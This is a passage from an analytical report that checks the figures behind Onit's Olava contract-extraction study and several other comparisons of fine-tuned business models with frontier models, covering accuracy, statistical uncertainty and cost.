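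Olava came first on both overall measures. It scored 0.842 on micro F1, which pools the answers from every field, against 0.820 for the best rival. On macro F1, which gives each field equal weight however few labels it has, Olava scored 0.812 and the closest rival, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.797.

The rivals were strong, but the researchers didn't test general models at their best. They ran GPT-5.4 and the two Claude models at medium effort, a setting that limits how long a model reasons before it answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro came out in 2025. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), which took effect days after the paper appeared, already lists Opus 4.7 at the same price per token as Opus 4.6. The models and settings tested are probably close to what an ordinary buyer would have used that spring.

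### Scoring one field

End Date, the day on which a contract runs out, shows how the scoring works and how few answers can separate two models. The F1 formula can be rewritten in terms of counts:

F1 = 2 × correct answers ÷ (answers given + labels)

Olava scored 0.720 on the end-date field and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.833. If each contract has at most one end date, the counts that fit the published scores are nine correct dates for Olava, with 25 answers and labels combined, and ten for Gemini, with 24. If 12 of the contracts have an end date, Olava gave 13 dates and got nine right, for a precision of 69% and a recall of 75%. Gemini gave 12 dates and got ten right, which is 83% on both. The whole gap of 0.113 therefore comes from Gemini giving one more correct date and one fewer date overall.

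A wrong date lowers the score more than a blank does, because it counts as an answer given and the correct label is still missed. If Olava had left one of its four wrong dates blank, it would have scored 0.750. The scoring therefore favours a model that gives no answer when it is likely to be wrong.

Some of Olava's leads are just as small. It led alone on Termination for Convenience because it got all 24 contracts right and three rivals each got 23. On Parties, its lead of 0.01 amounts to about one name, if each contract has two parties.

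### Where Olava did well and badly

Olava led outright on five fields and tied for the lead on four. It came within 0.05 of the leader on ten more and trailed by more than 0.05 on seven, mostly dates, durations and money. Its worst field was Annual Contract Value, where it scored 0.333, although no model scored above 0.476.

Lincoln and colleagues attribute much of this weakness to ambiguous contracts and to how they defined and matched the fields. That is plausible for fields where every model struggled, but less so for End Date, where both Google models scored 0.833. A shortage of training examples doesn't explain the pattern either. Olava scored only 0.632 on Executed Date, which was labelled in about 97% of the training documents, but 1.000 on Renewal Notice Period, which was labelled in only 25%.

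The table below gives separate averages of the paper's field scores for the eight fields that require passages of text and the 18 that require shorter answers.

| Model | All 26 fields | 8 text fields | Other 18 fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olava Extract | 0.812 | 0.848 | 0.797 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.797 | 0.823 | 0.785 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.794 | 0.809 | 0.788 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.771 | 0.734 | 0.788 |
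| GPT-5.4 | 0.769 | 0.745 | 0.779 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.766 | 0.805 | 0.748 |

Most of the variation is in the text fields. On the other 18 fields, Olava leads the next model by less than 0.01, and five of the six models are within 0.02 of one another.

Olava also had the highest precision in the study, which the researchers describe as fewer hallucinated and unsupported extractions. GPT-5.4 had better recall, so it found more of the relevant information in the contracts. The better choice depends on the job. A reviewer can check a wrong extraction against the contract, but a missed clause gives them no extraction to check. In a search for liabilities before a company takeover, missing a clause may well be the more expensive mistake.

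### How large the sampling error might be

Lincoln and colleagues report a single run and give no confidence intervals. They list confidence intervals, significance tests and a measure of agreement between annotators as further work. A rough estimate is still possible. If each of the 508 labels were an independent question that Olava answered correctly with probability 0.842, the standard error of its score would be

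√(0.842 × 0.158 ÷ 508) ≈ 0.016

Olava's lead of 0.022 is worth roughly 11 correct answers out of 508. The best rival's score would have a standard error of about 0.017. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of their difference would be about 0.024, slightly more than the lead itself, and a 95% interval for the lead would run from about −0.024 to +0.068.

This calculation is rough, partly because F1 is not a simple proportion and also depends on how many wrong answers a model gives. The labels are also not independent, because they come from only 24 contracts, with about 21 labels each. An oddly drafted contract can cause several errors at once, so the 508 labels provide less information than 508 independent ones would. The usual correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of labels per contract and ρ is the correlation between errors within a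 contract. Even a correlation of 0.05 would double the variance.

Pairing, by contrast, lowers the standard error. All six models processed the same contracts and will often make errors on the same clauses, so some of the chance variation cancels out when one model's score is subtracted from another's. If the two models' results had a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference would halve. Under these guesses, the two corrections roughly offset each other and leave the standard error near 0.024, but different guesses could raise or lower it.

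Onit could replace the guesses with a calculation, because it has each model's answer to each question. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for standard errors that account for both clustering and pairing, and recommends publishing the standard errors with the scores. It also recommends sampling several answers to each question, which would show how much a model's score varies from run to run.

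The published field scores allow a paired comparison of Olava and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Olava scored higher on 15 of the 26 fields, lower on seven and the same on four, and its macro average was 0.016 higher. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) restates the paired standard error formula, which divides the standard deviation of the per-question differences between two models by the square root of the number of questions. Applied to the 26 fields instead of to questions, the formula gives a standard error of 0.014, based on a standard deviation of 0.072.

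More than half of that macro lead comes from Renewal Notice Period, on which Gemini scored 0.750 and the other five models scored 1.000. If the test contracts resemble the training documents, about six of them have a label for this field. Without this field, Olava's lead over Gemini falls from 0.016 to 0.007. This calculation doesn't show how the models would do on 24 different contracts, and the fields are not a random sample, but the result agrees with the rough estimate above. The data are compatible with a small lead for Olava, a tie, or a small lead for the best rival.

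Picking a winner from six models is also a problem, because one would come first by chance even if all six were equally good. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison* addresses this by testing all the models together before comparing any two.

### The effect of strict matching

Strict matching can mark an answer wrong when its content is right. In tests reported in *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), a model returned a book's identification number correctly but left off the prefix "ISBN:", and exact matching counted the answer as an error. It also counted as an error a description of someone as an "American country music artist" when the source did not mention a nationality. Both errors lower precision by the same amount, although the missing prefix would do no harm in most databases and the nationality was invented. Olava's high precision is therefore weaker evidence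 about hallucination than it looks.

Long text answers can differ in the most ways without being wrong. *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction* (2026) scored models' extractions from scientific papers under strict, medium and lenient matching. As matching loosened, scores rose most on open-ended extraction, where models had often found the right information but added detail, shortened it or split it between fields differently. Looser matching did not raise scores on exact counts and totals. In Onit's study, the open-ended fields are the eight text fields, where Olava's lead is largest.

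Training teaches a model where the labels usually begin and end and how they are worded. A general model with no worked examples has to guess. Some of the rivals' scores look more like bad guesses than failures to read the contracts. Opus 4.6 scored 0.792 on Contract Name, which corresponds to 19 of 24 contracts, while four of the other models scored about 0.96. A frontier model could probably find the titles of the other five contracts. GPT-5.4 scored 0.475 on Payment Term, where every other model scored at least 0.800. If Opus had matched Olava on Contract Name alone, Olava's macro lead over it would have shrunk from 0.018 to 0.012.

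The researchers suggest that matching criteria explain much of the gap on the fields where Olava was weak, and they propose converting answers to a standard form before comparing them. Matching criteria could also explain its rivals' weak fields, and rescoring this way might help the rivals more than Olava.

Output format can affect scores a great deal in other tests. *PromptPort* (Kotte, 2026) tested six families of models on 37,346 examples of camera data and recovered 6 to 8 F1 points by putting the output into a standard form. That is about three times Olava's lead over the best rival. The models included the very small Gemma-2B, whose score more than doubled, from 0.116 to 0.246, under scoring that allowed for bad formatting. Frontier models follow format instructions far better than Gemma-2B, so they probably lost fewer points to formatting in Onit's test.

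If a company's contract database accepts only one layout, a model trained to produce it reliably still saves work. But a buyer could get some of the same benefit by putting three or four worked examples into a general model's prompt, or by writing a short program to tidy the output. Onit's test includes neither option.

### Recalculating the cost

Lincoln and colleagues ran Olava in two ways. In the first, it processed all 24 contracts in one batch, which took 387 seconds on two H200 GPUs at $4.01 an hour each. The cost per contract should be:

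- 387 seconds × 2 GPUs = 0.215 GPU-hours
- 0.215 GPU-hours × $4.01 = $0.86
- $0.86 ÷ 24 contracts = $0.036

The paper reports $0.018, which counts only one GPU. Its figure for the second method, in which Olava read one contract at a time, also counts only one. That method took 131.55 seconds on average, which costs the reported $0.147 with one GPU and $0.293 with two.

| Model | Reported cost per contract | Charging for both GPUs | With a 50% batch discount |
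|---|---|---|---|
| Olava Extract, batched | $0.018 | $0.036 | – |
| Olava Extract, one at a time | $0.147 | $0.293 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $0.149 | – | $0.075 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | $0.187 | – | $0.094 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $0.258 | – | $0.129 |
| GPT-5.4 | $0.262 | – | $0.131 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $0.456 | – | $0.228 |

Even with the cost of both GPUs included, Olava is still about four times cheaper than Gemini 2.5 Pro, the cheapest rival, when it processes contracts in a batch. When it processes them one at a time, it costs more than every rival except Sonnet 4.6. The paper describes Olava as competitive with the cheapest rival even one contract at a time, but that is true only if the cost of a single GPU is counted. Its cost advantage over rivals other than Sonnet 4.6 therefore depends on batching. Processing the 24 contracts one after another would have taken about 53 minutes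 on the same machines, roughly eight times as long as the batch.

The abstract's savings of 78% to 97% are also inconsistent with the paper's table. At $0.018 a contract, Olava costs 88% less than the cheapest rival and 96% less than the most expensive. At $0.036, it costs 76% to 92% less. No single cost for Olava gives both of the abstract's figures, because saving 78% against the cheapest rival requires a cost of about $0.033 a contract, and saving 97% against the most expensive requires about $0.014.

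The rivals' costs may be too high for a fair comparison with batch processing. The researchers calculated them from the tokens used and published API rates, and don't mention a batch discount. The response times they list, about 90 to 350 seconds, suggest ordinary live requests. Anthropic charged half price at the time for work that could wait. For Opus 4.6, that meant $2.50 instead of $5 per million input tokens and $12.50 instead of $25 per million output tokens. The last column of the table applies that discount to the Claude models and assumes the same one for Google and OpenAI, which reduces Olava's cost advantage over the cheapest rival to about two to one.

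How long a model reasons also affects its cost. Sonnet 4.6 cost three-fifths as much per token as Opus 4.6 but 77% more per contract. If both read the same input at standard prices, Sonnet generated about 20,000 more tokens per contract than Opus. Most of Sonnet's output was presumably reasoning, since filling in 26 fields takes far fewer tokens. A lower effort setting might have cut the bill considerably, but the effect on accuracy is unknown.

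Onit also compared Olava only with expensive models. In May 2026 Anthropic sold a smaller general model, Claude Haiku 4.5, at a fifth of the price of Opus 4.6. With the same token use as Opus, Haiku would have cost about $0.052 per contract, or $0.026 with the batch discount, compared with $0.036 for Olava. Anthropic's *Pricing* now lists Haiku 5.5, which the company sells for extraction among other tasks, at a fiftieth of the Opus 4.6 price for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. At the same token use, that comes to about half a cent per contract. Onit's study contains no accuracy score for either Haiku model, so these estimates show only that a low price does not require self-hosting.

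All of Olava's cost figures include GPU time only when the GPUs are working. A company that rents or buys two H200s also pays for them when they are idle, so its true cost depends on how many contracts it has.

### Why a tie would be enough

These doubts weaken Onit's ranking more than its case against the assumption. If valuable business AI had to come from the largest models, Olava should have fallen clearly short, and it didn't. At the bottom of the rough interval above, it would trail the best rival by about 2.4 points of micro F1. Clustering could widen that gap somewhat, and lenient matching might take away a few more points. Even so, a model that runs on two GPUs did roughly as well as strong frontier models on a task that legal departments already give to staff and contractors. That is good evidence against the ability claim for this kind of work.

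It is less clear whether any of the models meets the standard a legal department needs. Lincoln and colleagues call Olava "human comparable", but their results include no human reviewers. They rely on earlier studies in the same series, which compared other models with lawyers and legal invoice reviewers. The scores of 0.333 for annual contract value and 0.632 for signing date are low enough that someone would have to check at least those fields. Checking may cost far more than the model does. If a reviewer earns $60 an hour, two minutes of checking costs $2, so the difference between $0.036 and $0.149 is small by comparison.

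The study also provides little evidence about the effect of model size, because Onit has not disclosed how many parameters Olava has. The results do not include the base model before its legal training, so it is unclear how much the 89,517 labels improved its performance. A frontier model fine-tuned on the same labels might have beaten Olava comfortably, though that wouldn't show that the task requires a frontier model.

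In May 2026, the evidence for Olava's commercial value was mostly a forecast. According to Onit's blog post *When the Hype Outruns the Infrastructure*, from about the same time, Olava was still in development, and Onit expected to use it in its own legal department within weeks and begin customer pilots soon afterwards. Onit now markets Olava as part of its platform for legal departments, so it has an interest in the result. Onit also argues in the post that the lasting value in legal AI lies in the records, integrations and customer relationships around a model, and that the models themselves are becoming commodities. If that is right, Olava could be worth building for Onit even if it only matches its rivals, because Onit already has the customers and the contracts.

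The test set is also narrow. The researchers want to add amendments, statements of work, order forms and schedules, which are common in real contract archives and often change the terms of an earlier document. A model that extracts terms accurately from one complete agreement may still report a renewal date that a later amendment has replaced.

As of early December 2026, Onit appears to have published no corrected version, and no one else seems to have replicated the study or replied to it in detail. Outsiders can now test at least one specialised contract model themselves. LawFuel's press release *Ivo Becomes The First Legal AI Company to Publish a Free Open-Source* (2026) announces that the contract-software company Ivo has released Ivo Sage, a model trained for long contract tasks that anyone can download and run for free. Researchers could test it alongside the frontier models on public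 contracts, using several runs, worked examples in every prompt and more than one matching rule.

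## Specialised models on other business tasks

Onit's contract model performed about as well as frontier models on one kind of document. Other companies and some university researchers have made similar comparisons on tasks ranging from tidying card transactions to writing legal memos, using models with under a billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. Most report that the specialised model did better, but some compared it only with its own base model before specialised training, and others with frontier models given very little instruction.

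### Models with fewer than ten billion parameters

Relation extraction means working out how two things named in a text are connected, for example that a person founded a company. Developers use it to turn text into searchable databases. In *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, Christou and Tsoumakas (2026) trained five models with between 360 million and 3 billion parameters for this task. In each test question, the model had to label the relationship between two names marked in a passage. Across seven general benchmarks, a model with half a billion parameters averaged an F1 score of 0.828, compared with 0.693 for GPT-5.4 and 0.662 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers estimate that it answers in about 22 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card.

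Both researchers work at a Greek university and have no model to sell, but their set-up favoured the trained models, which had learned from up to 200,000 labelled examples. The frontier models got a list of permitted labels but no examples, GPT-5.4 ran without extended reasoning, and an answer counted only if it matched the label exactly. On one benchmark, CoNLL04, the types of the two names (person, organisation, place) determine the right label, so a lookup table scores 1.000. The half-billion-parameter model scored 0.993 there and GPT-5.4 scored 0.926. A sentence or two in the prompt explaining the rule would probably have closed that gap.

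The small models had a much larger lead on PG-Fiction, a set of passages from novels. A trained 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.749, while the best general model scored 0.334. But the labels for that set were generated by GPT-4o, and 90 of the 137 labels it used were outside the scheme it was supposed to follow. When the researchers scored only the official labels, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.324 to 0.440 and the trained model's score barely changed.

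Extra size added little after this training. The 3-billion-parameter version of the model averaged 0.824 on the general benchmarks, slightly below the half-billion-parameter version. RoBERTa, a 125-million-parameter classifier with an older design, averaged 0.826. It chooses from a fixed set of labels and can't generate text, so a company with this task and enough training examples may not need a generative model.

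*Small Language Models for Efficient Agentic Tool Calling* (Jhandi, Kazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a far bigger gap in tool calling, where a model writes requests to other programs. The researchers, who work for Amazon Web Services, trained OPT-350M, a 350-million-parameter model that Meta released in 2022, on 187,542 examples from the ToolBench benchmark. The trained model passed 77.55% of 1,100 test requests, while ChatGPT passed 26.00% and Claude 2.73%.

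The paper gives no version for ChatGPT or Claude and lists them at 175 billion and 52 billion parameters, so its results are not evidence about the frontier models of late 2025. The strongest rival, at 30.18%, was ToolLLaMA, a seven-billion-parameter model from the 2023 project that created ToolBench. Claude passed on 30 of 1,100 requests, which looks more like a failure to follow ToolBench's required format than an inability to choose a tool. Every training example for the small model used that format. ChatGPT also graded the results by reading each model's steps without running the calls, so a well-formatted but useless call could pass. The researchers acknowledge that their training data and test are closely linked. They infer savings from the model's size, and they trained it on a cloud service that Amazon sells.

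Mastercard's work is better evidence that companies find small models useful, although it didn't test a frontier model. The company already uses a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B to turn the cryptic text on card transactions into ten fields, such as the merchant's name, street and phone number. In *How Small Can You Go?*, Huang, Drietomský and colleagues (2026) looked for a smaller replacement, testing each candidate on 1,213 records that experts had labelled.

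| Model | Parameters | F1 | Records with all ten fields right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production model (Llama 3.1) | 8 billion | 96.95% | 92.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 4 billion | 96.60% | 91.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.8 billion | 94.75% | 87.6% |
| Gemma 3 | 270 million | 87.35% | 73.1% |

The four-billion-parameter model got nine fewer records completely right than the production model. The true gap may be a little wider, because the researchers picked each candidate's best checkpoint by its score on the test set. The 0.8-billion-parameter model's F1 score is also close to the production model's, but it would produce roughly 49 million more faulty records for every billion transactions, which matters at Mastercard's scale.

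The four-billion-parameter model processed only 1.2 times as many records per second as an eight-billion one on the same workstation, so halving the size mainly saves memory. The researchers also ran the small models on Databricks, a commercial platform, to check whether their scores would hold. Most did, but the Aya family lost 3 to 5 points for reasons the researchers couldn't identify.

Training made a large difference in this study. The best untrained model scored 75.8%, even though its prompt contained Mastercard's rules for every field. With the same prompt, the untrained Llama model added an eleventh field to 69% of its answers. The extra field doesn't lower the F1 score, but it could break software that expects ten.

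### From 24 to 120 billion parameters

RegGenome, a company that grew out of research at the University of Cambridge, turns financial regulations into structured data. Its specialised model appears to be a fine-tuned Mistral model with 24 billion parameters. *Transforming AI from Generalist Tools to Specialised Teammates* (Ashton-Lelliott and Wardrop, 2025) compared it with six hosted models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, at sorting anti-money-laundering rules into 164 categories. RegGenome's model beat the best of the six, Gemini 2.5 Pro, by 16 percentage points, or 38% in relative terms.

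Together, those two figures imply F1 scores of about 0.58 and 0.42. On cryptocurrency rules, which have 190 categories, a lead of 21 points, or 72%, implies scores of about 0.50 and 0.29. The better model therefore still made many mistakes. The researchers present it as an assistant to a human analyst and estimate that it cuts review time by up to 40%.

The categories come from RegGenome's own taxonomy, which its model had learned in training and the general models had not. A version of the model scored 0.38 on taxonomies it hadn't trained on. The model cost an eightieth as much to run as Gemini, but this figure is based on the time the job took on one rented GPU and excludes idle hours. Ashton-Lelliott works for RegGenome, and Wardrop founded the research project behind its taxonomy. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Study* (2025), nearly 100 regulators and commercial customers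 use RegGenome's data.

Harvey's firm-knowledge model, with 27 billion parameters, handles a less clearly defined task. A lawyer asks for earlier matters that resemble a new one, and the model searches about 100 million tokens of invented client files. Harvey and a partner company, Engram, had an open-weight Qwen model explore the files in advance. It wrote a million tokens of organised notes, and further training put some of that knowledge into its weights. Harvey reports that this raised the share of marking criteria the model met by more than 15%, cut its token use by 58% and cut the cost per query by 90%. The model's quality was "competitive" with that of frontier models but not better.

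On the headline measure, points per 100,000 tokens, this model scored 190.8 and the best frontier set-up scored 129.3. That measure rewards brevity as well as quality, so a model could lead on it while giving worse answers. The frontier models also had to search the files from scratch, without the prepared notes this model had. Harvey gives no result for a frontier model with those notes, so its results don't separate the benefit of preparation from that of training.

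Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, trained a 120-billion-parameter model called Koa to run agents inside that software. Working with NVIDIA, its researchers started from Nemotron-3-Super, an open-weight NVIDIA model. Salesforce developers already write specifications that tell an agent which tools it has and which steps to follow. The researchers used such specifications to generate simulated customers and conversations. They then trained the model with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and rewarded it for each part of a request it resolved. When a request needed customer data, the model earned the reward only if it got the answer through a successful tool call.

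*Salesforce Koa* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tests the Koa model on 97 tasks in areas such as marketing, customer service and field repairs. A task counts as completed only if the agent passes every check, including whether it left the right records in the database. Koa completed 87%, compared with 79% for the base model it was trained from. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash each completed 91%.

Those scores equal 84 whole tasks for Koa, 77 for its base and 88 for each of the two leaders. Koa's score has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the test can't show with much confidence that Koa is better than its base or worse than the leaders. It does support the more modest conclusion that the training brought Koa level with a 550-billion-parameter NVIDIA model that had not received it.

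Koa did relatively better on a set of tool calls labelled by people at Salesforce. It chose the right tool and filled in the details correctly 84.8% of the time, compared with 84.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 81.9% for the base model it was trained from and 78.8% for GPT-5.5. The published scores are all consistent with a test set of 349 examples. If so, Koa's lead over Gemini is two examples. Compressing the finished model to 8 bits per parameter also appeared to gain it two examples. Compression shouldn't improve a model, which suggests that a difference this small could be noise.

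GPT-5.5 chose the right tool slightly more often than Koa but lost points on details, such as which value to put in which field. On a second test set, which used synthetic examples and language models as judges, GPT-5.5 scored 90.2% and Koa scored 84.7%, level with its base model. On Tau2Bench, a public customer-service benchmark, GPT-5.5 scored 84.0 and Koa 69.3. GPT-5.5 wasn't OpenAI's newest model by then. Koa's value to Salesforce therefore depends heavily on cost and control, but the paper's main results cover only accuracy.

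### Large open-weight models

Bridgewater, a hedge fund, wanted a model to decide which documents its investors should read. Bridgewater AIA Labs' *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* describes six such tasks. In one, the model must decide whether a news story is relevant and interesting, relevant but uninteresting, or irrelevant. For example, news of a small company's share sale is about finance but seldom matters to a fund that bets on whole economies.

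Frontier models averaged about 50% accuracy when given a plain description of each task. Instructions from Bridgewater's experts raised that to the mid-70s, and automatic prompt-tuning added nothing. The best frontier model reached 78.2%, just short of the 80% the investors said they needed before trusting a system in daily work. Bridgewater's fine-tuned version of Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model with 235 billion parameters, reached 84.7%, which meant 30% fewer mistakes than the best frontier model. It also cost 13.8 times less per task.

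Most of the difficulty was in the labels. Bridgewater first bought labels from outside contractors, and a model trained on them did badly because many were wrong. Having experts redo everything would have cost too much, so the team found the doubtful labels in three steps:

1. Train a model on the contractors' labels.
2. Run that model on the same documents it had trained on.
3. Send an expert only the documents on which the model and the contractor disagreed.

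If a model can't reproduce a label it was trained on, the document is probably difficult or the label is wrong. The method works best on scattered mistakes, because if the contractors made the same mistake consistently, the model would learn it and there would be no disagreement to flag.

The team then used GRPO with several changes. Alternating batches from the six tasks, instead of mixing the tasks within each batch, improved accuracy by 12.1%. The team also used on-policy distillation with the model's own best checkpoint so far as the teacher, so no frontier model was needed to teach it. This added 3.1% over using the untrained base as the teacher.

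Bridgewater AIA Labs published the work with Thinking Machines Lab, whose training service the team used. The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* notes that this was an internal evaluation by two companies with an interest in the result. The companies' post also doesn't give the number of test documents, so readers can't judge how much of the 6.5-point lead might be due to chance. However, Bridgewater built the model for its own investors and says it is accurate enough for their daily work.

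Some of the same people later trained Kimi K2.6, a model with a trillion parameters, to turn questions in English into SQL, the language that most business databases use. *Putting Task Expertise into RL*, by Zhu, Jin and colleagues, reports 91.37% accuracy at $0.035 per question, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra scored in the mid-80s. When the trained model answered each question 16 times and took the most common result, it reached 92.97% at $0.56 per question. The paper says the model beats the two frontier models at 12–15% of their cost. That implies the frontier models cost about $0.25 per question if the comparison uses single answers, or about $4 if it uses the 16-answer version.

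Bad labels were the main obstacle here too. The researchers checked 2,500 training examples from BIRD, a widely used public benchmark, and found that more than half of the reference answers were wrong. OpenAI's o3 caught only a quarter of the errors that human experts found. After the experts corrected the training data, the standard method reached 88.55%.

The rest of the gain came from changing the reward. The usual method rewards a query if it returns the right result on one database, but a wrong query can do that by luck. For example, a query that averages the price of items will match one that averages the value of orders if every order contains one item. In a trial run, 32.8% of rewards went to queries that were not equivalent to the right answer. The researchers added a program that checks for equivalence and reduced the reward when a query failed the check.

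The model's score of 92.97% is not really comparable with the human score of 92.96%, which the researchers say it passes. The human score comes from the original BIRD benchmark, while the model's comes from a corrected version of part of it. The researchers and an earlier team had found errors in 52.8% of the examples in that part. The comparison with frontier models is sounder because all the models were tested on the corrected version, though the trained model may have benefited from learning the correctors' habits. The code and data are public, so outsiders can check this result more easily than most in this section.

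### Harvey's legal agents

In Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, a model receives a client's files and a short request, and must produce a finished memo or marked-up contract. Fireworks ran Kimi K2.6 on such tasks, kept the attempts that met the marking criteria and fine-tuned the model on them. The fine-tuned model met every criterion on 15 of 100 test tasks, up from 11 before fine-tuning, for $84. Claude Opus 4.7 met every criterion on 14, for $954.

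A difference of one task is a tie, and a gain of four could easily be chance. Little of the saving comes from specialisation. The untrained Kimi model passed 11 tasks for $75, so the company would have saved most of the money just by switching to an open-weight model. Each passed task cost $6.82 before training and $5.60 after it, compared with $68 for Opus. Opus met more of the individual criteria, 91.1% against 87.6% for the fine-tuned model, so a lawyer who has to check and finish every draft anyway might prefer its drafts.

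Harvey's later model, Tenet, was based on Kimi K3 and trained much more heavily. The team wrote about 1,750 practice assignments, each with files and an expert marking scheme, and used no customer data. Kimi K2.6 acted as judge. The reward combined the share of criteria met with the number of legal issues solved, gave a bonus for a perfect result and slightly favoured shorter documents.

Fireworks, which supplied the training platform, reports that Tenet fully passed 19.7% of the held-out tasks, compared with 10.8% for its base model, Kimi K3. The cost per task rose from $5.62 to $5.92, but the cost per passed task fell from about $52 to $30. Tenet ranked second on this benchmark and first on a related one for in-house contract work, where it scored 11.3% to the base model's 9.3%, a difference equivalent to one of the benchmark's 50 tasks.

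Harvey wrote the main benchmark, and the practice assignments used in training have the same structure. A model trained this way might learn only to satisfy one style of marking, so results on other companies' tests are more informative. Tenet scored 55.5% on a contract-negotiation benchmark from the company Crosby, run with Crosby's software and judges, and the untrained Kimi K3 scored 49.3%.

Training added about 6.5 points to Tenet's score on APEX Agents, a test from the data company Mercor. The full reported gain is about 15 points, from 58.8% to 74.0%, but the two scores come from different harnesses, the software that gives a model its files and tools. Harvey says in the appendix to its announcement that the untrained Kimi K3 scores 67.5% in Harvey's own harness, so more than half of the gain came from the change of harness.

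Harvey has also trained GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, for two narrower products. One of them, Review Table, fills in a spreadsheet from up to 10,000 documents, with a citation for each answer. Harvey reports that the trained model beat the strongest alternatives by 3.6 points on answers and 12.1 on citations, at about a tenth of the cost per cell. Harvey trained the model inside the product, where it learned to leave a cell blank when the question didn't apply.

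The other product helps lawyers look for risks in a company that a client wants to buy. The company's files can run to 80 million tokens. No general model or coding agent met more than 43.8% of the criteria. Harvey gave GLM-5.2 a harness that lets it search the files with code and delegate reading to sub-agents, and the model met 46.1% before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning it on its own most thorough attempts raised that to 60.1%, mainly because it learned to delegate more. The published comparison includes no frontier model in the new harness, so the model's 14-point gain is the safest measure of training's effect.

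### Gains over the base and gains over the best rival

A company can use the gain over the untrained base to judge whether the training was worth doing, and the gain over the best general model to judge whether it could have bought something better.

| Specialised model | Task | Untrained base | After training | Best general model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | Relation extraction (F1) | – | 0.828 | 0.693 |
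| Qwen 3.5, 4 billion | Merchant records (F1) | 0.758 | 0.966 | None |
| RegGenome, apparently 24 billion | Money-laundering rules (F1) | – | About 0.58 | About 0.42 |
| Koa, 120 billion | Customer-management tasks | 79% | 87% | 91% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion | Document filtering | – | 84.7% | 78.2% |
| Kimi K2.6, 1 trillion | Questions to SQL | – | 91.4% | Mid-80s |
| Kimi K2.6, 1 trillion | Legal assignments, all criteria met | 11% | 15% | 14% |
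| Tenet, 2.8 trillion | Legal assignments, all criteria met | 10.8% | 19.7% | Higher than Tenet |

Training improved the base model's score in every case where the table reports one. The specialised models clearly beat the best general model on classification, extraction and SQL tasks, but tie with it or trail it on agent tasks. None of these studies reports results for a frontier model fine-tuned on the same examples, so the leads are over general models as a customer would ordinarily use them.

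The size of a specialised model's lead also depends on how well the general models were prompted. At Bridgewater, expert instructions raised the frontier models' scores by about 25 points, and the trained model beat the best of them by 6.5. If the team had used only the plain prompt, it could have reported a lead of about 35 points for the same model. Christou and Tsoumakas gave their frontier models little more than a list of labels, so their lead of 13.5 points might shrink considerably if the frontier models had good instructions. Bridgewater's result is more convincing, despite the smaller lead, because its experts first tried to get the most out of prompting.

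### What the successful tasks have in common

One explanation for the successes is that these tasks depend on private judgement. Bridgewater's investors disagree with the frontier models about what is interesting, and more public text wouldn't reveal their preferences. The Decoder takes the result as a sign that companies still hold a lot of valuable knowledge that the large labs haven't absorbed. Private judgement could also explain GPT-5.5's errors on Salesforce's human-labelled calls, where it picked the right tool but filled in the details differently from Salesforce's staff.

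But some of this private knowledge is convention rather than taste, such as which of 164 categories RegGenome would choose, or where Mastercard draws the line between a shop's name and its branch number. A company can write down many of these conventions for a general model to follow. Bridgewater's experience suggests that written conventions can teach a model most of what it needs, but that examples are needed for the rest.

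The successful projects all had a reliable way to tell good answers from bad ones. Mastercard had a set of expert labels, the SQL project had a corrected answer and a program that tests equivalence, and Harvey had a detailed marking scheme. Private judgement can't be the whole explanation for their success, because the SQL task involved almost none. Training still helped there, on a public benchmark in a language that every frontier model knows well. A fixed output format isn't essential either, since Tenet improved at writing memos.

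Building that check took much of the effort. The number of examples varied widely. The relation-extraction models learned from up to 200,000 and Mastercard's from 6,125, while Tenet had about 1,750 assignments, each of which it could attempt many times. A few thousand well-checked cases may therefore be enough for a company, but even a million records may not be if they are unreliable, as Bridgewater found with its contractors' labels.

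A company that trained a specialised model and found it no better than an existing model with a good prompt would have little reason to publish the result, so the success rate among published studies is probably much higher than a typical company should expect.

### Whether longer tasks need larger models

Model size at first appears to rise with the length and openness of the task. Mastercard's transaction texts average about 35 characters, and a four-billion-parameter model handles them almost as well as one twice its size. Sorting regulations took a model of about 24 billion parameters, multi-step customer service took 120 billion, and long legal assignments took one to three trillion.

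But developers chose these sizes, and nobody in this group trained small and large models on the same long task. Bridgewater uses a large model for a short task, document filtering, and the team says it picked Qwen3-235B because researchers had already studied how well it responds to fine-tuning. Harvey's firm-knowledge model is small, with 27 billion parameters, but it searches 100 million tokens of files. It does this partly by writing notes, so it doesn't have to hold everything in its weights or reread the files for each question.

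The studies that compared model sizes used short tasks, on which a larger model helped up to a point and then made little further difference. Mastercard's F1 score rose by 6.6 points between Gemma models of 270 million and one billion parameters, and by another 2.3 points at four billion. In relation extraction, going from half a billion to three billion parameters brought no improvement on the general benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues' trillion-parameter model beat earlier SQL models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, but those were trained on different data, so size may not be the reason.

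The trained models get most short answers right but succeed less often on the long tasks. Even Tenet, the largest of them, fully completes only about one legal assignment in five. The standard is harsh, since an assignment must meet every criterion to count as complete, and frontier models also fail most of these tasks. Whether a company uses a specialised model or a general one for this kind of work, a lawyer will still have to correct the drafts.

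## Where large general models keep the lead

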